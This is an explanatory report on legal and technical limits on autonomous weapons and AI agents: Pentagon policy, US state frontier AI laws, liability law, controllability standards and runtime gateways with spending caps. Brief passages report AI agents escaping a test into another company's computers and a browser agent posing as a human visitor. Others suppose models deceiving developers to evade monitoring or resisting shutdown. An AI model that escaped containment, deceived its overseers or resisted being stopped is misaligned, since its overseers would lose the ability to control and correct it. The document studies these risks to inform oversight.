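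Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's prohibitions in full, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. For a similar reason, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Members can also leave a treaty after joining. Several European states have recently left the mine ban treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

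### The Pentagon's directive

Without a treaty, militaries write the main rules on autonomy themselves. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each target. The US government has explained that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that interpretation, a commander who decides to release a swarm over a defined area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if no human sees the individual targets.

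Before development begins on a weapon that requires review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. The same officials must approve it again before troops use it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand it. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. This requirement is similar to the safe state that road regulators require of a self-driving car.

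Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon during a war, so the waiver is available when the review matters most.

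The directive binds the armed services because their superiors can enforce it. It does little to restrain those superiors, since the executive branch can rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Because these reports come after the fact, they do not let legislators block a change, approval or deployment.

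In June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a new version. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) said in July that the push to integrate AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which weapons go to senior review, so a narrower one could exempt a weapon without changing the phrase about human judgment.

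The US military's targeting doctrine of April 2026 is also an internal rule. It sets out how commanders should plan and approve attacks. They normally follow it, but US joint doctrine lets them depart from it when they judge the circumstances exceptional. Neither the doctrine nor the directive gives a court or an outside regulator power to stop an attack.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

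A supplier can also try to impose limits through its contract. In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms did not allow the military to use the company's Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic refused. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies already governed such uses, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

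The second argument is somewhat persuasive even for people who share Anthropic's concern. Voters did not choose the company's executives, who could relax the restriction as easily as they imposed it. But a reply based on existing law is weak where the law doesn't require human control and the Pentagon can change the relevant policy by itself.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under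 another statute while it considered the case.

Neither interim ruling decided whether weapons need human control or whether the Pentagon must accept a supplier's restrictions. A final victory for Anthropic would protect it only from unlawful punishment, and the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day the talks collapsed.

Under the contract wording OpenAI published, the military may not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the US government explicitly distinguishes from control, so the clause may rule out very little. OpenAI has said the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. If so, a later change to the directive would not loosen the contract, although the original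 standard was already flexible.

A contractual limit is enforceable in principle, but only by the supplier, and only if it learns of a breach. Breaches are hard to detect when the customer works on classified networks. In November, Mother Jones reported that the Pentagon was using AI tools such as Claude in the war against Iran. The report doesn't show whether any particular use broke Anthropic's limits, and an outsider would have little means of finding out.

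### Human control over nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have made stronger promises of human control over nuclear launches than over conventional weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

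The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it is not a treaty. It does not provide for inspections or define human control, and neither government has a legal remedy if the other automates part of its launch system. Verification would be unusually hard because each side would have to let the other examine some of its most secret software.

The two governments seem to have discussed human control again since then. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to the United States, Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The United States did not go on to support a binding treaty in Geneva.

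American legislation is a little firmer. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Because this is in a statute, a president cannot delete it as he could a line in a policy review. But it is a declaration of policy, worded with "should" and carrying no penalty, so it would be hard to enforce.

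Some members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon through an autonomous system without meaningful human control. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and would also restrict autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. A spending ban would have more effect than a policy statement, because officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend can face prosecution.

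Most of these commitments concern the final decision. They give less attention to the warning systems used to determine whether an attack is under way, although the American pledge of 2022 also covers actions that inform the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Petrov had a reason to doubt the system and a few minutes to consider it. A rule that reserves the launch decision for a human would still allow a leader to rely on a single AI-produced assessment with no independent evidence. That leader may have neither a reason to doubt the assessment nor time to question it, and automation bias could make approval close to automatic.

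## Laws and promises that bind AI developers outside the EU

Several companies that build advanced AI models set conditions on their own work before any American state regulated those models. A company's safety framework lists capabilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. For each one, it typically sets a threshold, describes tests for whether a model has crossed it, and lists the safeguards the company needs before releasing the model or developing it further.

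A bad test result can therefore stop a release, but the company sets the thresholds and, as under the EU's Code of Practice, judges its own safeguards.

### What Anthropic's pledge was worth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

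There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one company pauses and its rivals do not, the least careful developer may end up with the most advanced models. But a company has the most to lose from pausing when competition is close, so the exception applies when the pledge would have mattered most. No regulator or court could hold Anthropic to the earlier version. The argument about rivals also supports a law that binds all developers at once.

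### How California enforces a company's own rules

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

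California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish, "implement" and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

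A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's or user's control, or gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction.

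SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model that could do these things, but it requires a developer to describe how it approaches the risks, including how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A framework with high thresholds and mild safeguards could satisfy the statute.

Large developers must comply with their frameworks. One that releases a model without a safeguard its framework requires, for example, breaks state law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest ones. The maximum was $10 million until legislators reduced it, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

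A developer can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If Anthropic had put its pledge in a framework governed by SB 53, the state could have enforced the pledge until the company removed it, but could not have prevented the removal.

SB 53's reporting requirements are stronger. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but they cover a period when a model may already be working as an agent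 inside the company without the public's knowledge.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers, which would not qualify on that ground if nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

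The office depends mostly on what companies tell it. The act therefore prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who assess or manage safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed a more direct limit in June 2025, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

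An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, shows how such a ban could work. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

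This draft answers all five questions about a binding limit by identifying the developer, the deployment, the level of risk, the enforcer and the penalty. Its weak point is the word "unreasonable", because a court would have had to decide how much risk of a disaster is reasonable, relying largely on tests the developer had designed and run.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) still lists the prohibition in its summary of that version. But Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the earlier text with one close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends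 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not ban deploying unreasonably risky models and has no equivalent of the EU Code's commitment to withhold them.

From 1 January 2027, the amended act prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office can ask for more information. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the act does not empower the office to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A developer that does not file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

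### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois became the third US state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws. The act also prevents cities and counties from regulating AI themselves.

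The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification, since the other two states rely on documents that developers write about themselves. An auditor with good access could find that a company had skipped a test its framework required. But the company hires the auditor, and a company with a lax framework could still pass because the audit concerns compliance.

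| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
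| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

*New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) gives the Illinois reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the dates and penalties. In December 2026, only the California law was in force.

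Two California bills from 2025 also concern who should check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill would have limited how much an AI system may do on its own.

### Orders and agreements in Washington

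President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals with agents mainly as tools for criminals. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including by people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order could lead to more prosecutions under existing criminal law, but it does not require developers to keep a person in the loop.

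American cybersecurity agencies and their foreign partners have issued more detailed advice on agents. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, logging what it does and having people oversee it. AI Agent Store (2026), a vendor that publishes a digest of agent policy, reports that the agencies urged operators of critical infrastructure to delay using agents until these controls were in place. Ignoring this advice does not itself break any law, but a court might later treat it as evidence of carelessness.

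On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Like the Illinois act, the accord calls for an auditor, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable, whereas the Illinois attorney general can sue under the act.

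The state laws could also lose force. Congress can pass a statute that overrides (pre-empts) them, and SB 53 expressly gives way where this happens. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order alone could not repeal those laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken the rules. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses much of the states' vocabulary but treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. An agent's escape from a test could therefore qualify.

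SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. It would therefore have been little help to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### China, South Korea and Singapore

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator, issued opinions on "intelligent agents". According to AI Agent Store, the document defines what agents can do, provides for classifying them and for official filing in sensitive sectors, and announces technical standards for matters such as agents' identities.

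In China, "opinions" are normally policy documents that guide officials, while companies' duties come from laws and from regulations with titles such as "measures" or "provisions". The filing requirement probably binds companies only if such a regulation contains it. However, Chinese regulators often turn such policy into rules, and companies that need the regulators' goodwill may comply early.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been legally binding since 22 January 2026. It requires companies that provide high-impact AI, such as systems used in healthcare or lending, to manage risks and arrange human supervision. An authority can enforce these duties with administrative fines, but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

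Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in the same month. It recommends restricting the tools and data an agent can use and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to undo. This is much closer to an approval gate than Korea's general duty to supervise. But the framework is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

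*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed over 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia and found a recurring conflict between requirements for human control and the autonomy of AI systems. A general duty to supervise leaves companies to resolve this conflict themselves, except where the rules list specific actions that need approval.

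### Responsibility after the harm

Even where no rule restricts an AI agent in advance, a court may make someone pay for the harm it causes. Under tort law, people can claim compensation from someone who injured them through carelessness or sold them a defective product. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The person they act for, called the principal, is usually liable for what they do within their authority, as an employer is for a delivery driver.

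American agency law recognises only people, organisations and governments as agents, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Courts may still borrow principles from agency law. Baker McKenzie expects disputes to depend on the instructions, credentials and system access that a company gave its software, and on how it presented the software's authority to customers.

A US federal statute from 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. Under the statute, a contract does not lose its validity merely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound. A company whose agent accepts a bad price therefore cannot get out of the deal just because no employee saw it.

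In 2025, California went further by barring companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame others who were also at fault. The statute applies to AI in general, so it covers the developer of a small customer service agent as well as the companies that SB 53 regulates.

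Courts can use computer access law to restrict what an AI agent does before more harm occurs. A large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had entered password-protected parts of the marketplace's site through customers' accounts while disguised as a human visitor. Baker McKenzie reports that the trial court temporarily barred this access and rejected the argument that users' permission automatically extended to the agent. The order is on hold during an appeal. If the ruling is upheld, website owners could exclude an agent even when a customer wants to use it.

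### Where agency law fails

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual methods of controlling a human agent work badly on software. Employers use bonuses and penalties to align an employee's interests with their own, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily value money. Its failures often come from incompetence, which a bonus would not fix. Programming it to care about its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

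Like Gardhouse and colleagues, Kolt doubts that human supervisors can keep up with AI agents. A company could use other agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways. Enforcement is difficult too. The threat of prison or a damaged reputation would not deter software. Shutting down an agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some agents might resist.

These objections apply to disciplining the agent itself. They do not rule out making its developer or user pay, which Kolt supports. A company does care about money, and it can redesign the agent, limit its access or decide not to use it.

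Kolt also identifies a problem with holding companies liable. In agency law, a principal's responsibility depends partly on how much control they have over the agent. If courts applied this rule to software, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, which would give it an incentive to remove human oversight. California's statute blocks the simplest version of the defence that the company lacked control.

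Although a company cannot argue that "the agent did it by itself", the law still lets it argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. For a highly unpredictable system, the two arguments are nearly the same. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

### Whether liability needs a forecast

Defenders of liability can reply that it does not require anyone to predict what agents will do. A legislator who writes an approval gate must decide in advance which actions are dangerous, whereas a court examines only an action that has already done harm and decides who should pay. Kolt's proposed test, for example, considers who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

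Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds can foresee wrong refunds without knowing which customers will receive them. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for harm even if it was careful, so the claimant would not need to prove carelessness.

This reply is persuasive about compensation but less so about prevention. Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that behaviour must be predictable for the law to deter it efficiently. A company that cannot estimate how often its agent will cause harm does not know how much to spend on preventing it. It might abandon a useful product or, if nobody has brought a claim yet, spend almost nothing on prevention.

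Liability also has the least effect on the disasters that the state laws address. A company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets and insurance, so losses beyond that point give it no further financial reason for caution. New York's amended act creates no private right to sue, and it still lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

Under agency law, an agent with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. This suggests that an AI agent built for medicine would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same work. Kolt warns that wealthy developers might then avoid making specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe.

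The three state frontier laws would not help a claimant of the imaginary benefits office, even if its agent ran on a frontier model, because wrongly suspended payments would fall far short of the laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the office were in California and a claimant lost her home, she could try to sue the private supplier, which could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously. The supplier would also struggle to argue that eviction was an unforeseeable result of stopping her rent money, but it could try to shift some of the blame to the caseworker by arguing that the caseworker should have used the dashboard to lift the suspension.

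## Technical standards for control and stopping

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop function but does not specify how fast a system must halt or how an inspector would test it. Technical standards, which expert committees draft and standards bodies publish, usually cover such details. Standards are voluntary unless something else makes them compulsory.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

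Some laws require people to follow a named standard. American workplace safety regulations do this for protective goggles and helmets, so an employer who ignores those standards breaks the regulation.

EU product law more often relies on a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write a standard that covers a legal requirement such as human oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirement, although they can still challenge an unsafe product. A provider may use another method but must show that it also meets the requirement, so many companies treat these standards as compulsory.

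Contracts can have a similar effect. A bank can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier holds a certain certificate, and an insurer can require a working spending limit as a condition of cover. Courts will enforce such terms, but usually only for the parties to the contract, who can also agree to drop them. An outsider harmed by the agent normally can't enforce the terms or stop the parties from dropping them.

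### What makes a system controllable

The main international document on stopping AI systems is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it as a technical specification, which they use when a subject is not ready for a full international standard.

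Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it shows its state to a controller clearly enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. An agent with a reliable stop button still fails the first condition if it provides no record of what it is doing.

The specification defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one, so a system is not in a safe state if nobody can tell whether its half-finished job will cause harm. A system is out of control when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. By this definition, an agent that has lost its network connection is out of control even if it is otherwise working correctly.

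TS 8200 also defines an atomic operation, which the system performs either completely or not at all. This idea from database engineering could help when someone halts the agent after six of ten linked payments. If the office's software held all ten and released them together, a halt would leave either all or none of them paid. Atomic operations would not help once the software had sent payments to other banks one at a time.

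The definition allows the controller to be either an authorised human or "another external agent", so a second program could control the system with no person watching. ISO/IEC describe the document's subject as the controllability of automated systems. This is a technical precondition for human oversight, but it does not ensure that a person oversees the system.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles AI. According to *Information technology* (2026), the edition from Slovenia's standards body, SIST, the standard suits organisations of any size or type that provide or use AI products. SIST published this edition in May 2026, after CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. A company can obtain a certificate under the standard, but the certificate covers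 how the company manages AI and does not show that a particular agent stops on command.

### The European drafts

CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for the AI Act. prEN 18229-3, on human oversight, is the one meant to provide the detail for Article 14. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Given that October deadline, a final version before 2027 seems unlikely. The standard will create no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the final version.

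The table of contents that DIN published lists clauses on several of the difficulties with Article 14. One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", and another covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, a problem that Gardhouse and colleagues raise as one of their main objections. The table also lists testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 refers only to overseers' awareness of it. A clause on "limitations on residual risk" suggests that providers could not leave unlimited risk for deployers to manage.

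The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval is not one of these categories and seems to appear only in the clauses on remote biometric identification, which include technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches. The draft follows Article 14 in this respect.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logs. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May, according to their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, but stresses that neither text was finished.

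To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI Act standard can skip the usual formal vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the standard's next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, a sound objection to its stop function could go unanswered in the first edition, which providers would follow when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

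One standard, EN 18286, may already have legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision. The presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal, so a provider should check there before relying on this entry. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management, not human oversight.

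### Failure rates in older safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, applies to safety functions, such as a circuit that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how much the function must reduce the risk and assign it one of four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum failure rate.

| Level | Rarely used function: share of demands on which it may fail | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
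|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 10<sup>-8</sup> |

AI standards have no comparable scale. Under TS 8200, control should ideally pass from the system to its controller within "reasonable" limits of time and effort. The European draft treats the reaction timeframe as part of risk management, so each provider would probably have to determine its own figure.

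The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, for which engineers have long records. Because a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, rather than at random, the standard prescribes design and testing methods for software instead of a failure rate.

Testing alone could hardly prove such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that a function has a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours of testing without one, or roughly 3,400 years on a single machine. A developer that updates its model every few months would have to argue after each update that the earlier test hours still counted.

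A standard could still set a maximum failure rate for the stop function. TS 8200 treats the system that provides control as separate from the AI, and engineers can build that system from simple, conventional components. A regulator could require that a cut-off fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 times it is triggered, without anyone estimating how often the model makes mistakes. That limit would cover the equipment, but not the time a person takes to notice a problem and press the button.

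### Official guidance on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative aims to help people adopt agents with confidence and to help agents work across different systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. The initiative does not itself propose any limits on agents, but better ways of identifying agents would make limits easier to enforce, since a bank cannot cap an agent's payments if it cannot tell which agent is paying.

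Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have issued more specific joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber and infrastructure security agency, announced on 1 May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

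Under that guidance, no office should let an agent suspend people's income, but the guidance is not law. The agencies also call the relevant standards immature and warn that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents.

### From a written rule to a check on each action

If an AI agent in an accounts department tries to pay a supplier's invoice, for example, the safest arrangement is for it to send a request to a separate gateway, which alone can reach the bank. The gateway can then apply several controls before any money moves.

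The first check is on the agent's permissions, which may allow it to pay approved suppliers but not to add new ones. The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting each agent's access, checking it at every request, and using credentials that expire. Permissions checked only when the agent starts up may have changed by the time it acts.

Their example is an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, deleting evidence of an attack. With narrower permissions, it could not have changed the logs, however persuasive the request.

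An approval gate, which Safin and Balta call a checkpoint, can hold payment of an invoice above a certain amount until a person consents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, in addition to observing the fixed checkpoints.

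The gateway next checks the spending and rate caps. It adds the invoice to a running total and refuses it if the total would exceed the limit. It then writes the request and the outcome to a log that the agent cannot alter. The stop function can also work through the gateway, by making it refuse every further request and cancelling the agent's credentials. This works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop, as long as the agent has no other route to the bank.

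*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that standards specify what to control but not how to enforce it. For example, AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A program cannot apply this until someone specifies which agents may do what, and to which data. Putting the rule in the model's instructions is not enough, because the model may misread it or follow only part of it.

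Their prototype therefore makes the decision outside the model, in three steps:

1. It intercepts an action before it takes effect and reduces it to who is acting, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to.
2. It compares these with a set of formal rules. If no rule permits the action, or the check crashes or runs out of time, the answer is no.
3. It carries out or blocks the action and records which rule applied and which version of the rules was in force.

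"Deontic" refers to the logic of permission, prohibition and duty. In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value transfer unless it presents an approval credential from a named treasury authority. Making the transfer creates a duty to file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days, unless the other party is exempt. Raising the threshold for high-value transfers requires a change to the written policy, which leaves a record. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with what they call authority creep, in which staff gradually relax the limits on a cautious pilot project until the system has powers that nobody decided to give it.

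In early measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so checking every action need not slow an agent much. But the team ran the test on a single machine with simulated credential checks, and was still working on connecting the prototype to commercial agent software. The system also enforces duties less firmly than prohibitions. It can block a prohibited transfer, but if the agent does not file a required report, the system can only alert someone after the deadline.

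A check like this cannot detect a harmful action that the rules allow. If a fraudster tricks the agent into paying an approved supplier's false invoice, the gateway classifies the payment as permitted.

Standards and prototypes are good evidence that engineers can specify a control precisely and build it, but they do not show how many companies use it or whether it is sufficient where they do. The Five Eyes agencies doubt that current tests can establish whether a control is sufficient, because small changes in wording can alter the results and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions.

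### Twenty payments a second

Caps and stop functions protect against different things. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a second and the gateway blocks any payment above €50. An overseer watching the agent needs 10 seconds to notice a fault and stop it.

At the maximum, the agent makes 20 payments of €50 every second, or €1,000 a second. It spends €10,000 in the 10 seconds before it stops, even though each of the 200 payments is within the cap. If the overseer is away for half an hour, the loss can reach €1.8 million.

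With a cap of €2,000 on the total, the agent reaches the limit after two seconds and the gateway refuses the forty-first payment. The organisation can lose at most €2,000, whether the overseer reacts in 10 seconds, in half an hour or not at all. In general, a total cap is the most that can be lost, whereas without one the possible loss is the payment rate multiplied by the cap per payment and the reaction time.

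This holds only if the cap stays in place until a person lifts it. If the total resets every hour, an unattended agent can spend €48,000 in a day. The repeat limit in EU trading rules avoids this problem because a member of staff has to switch the strategy back on.

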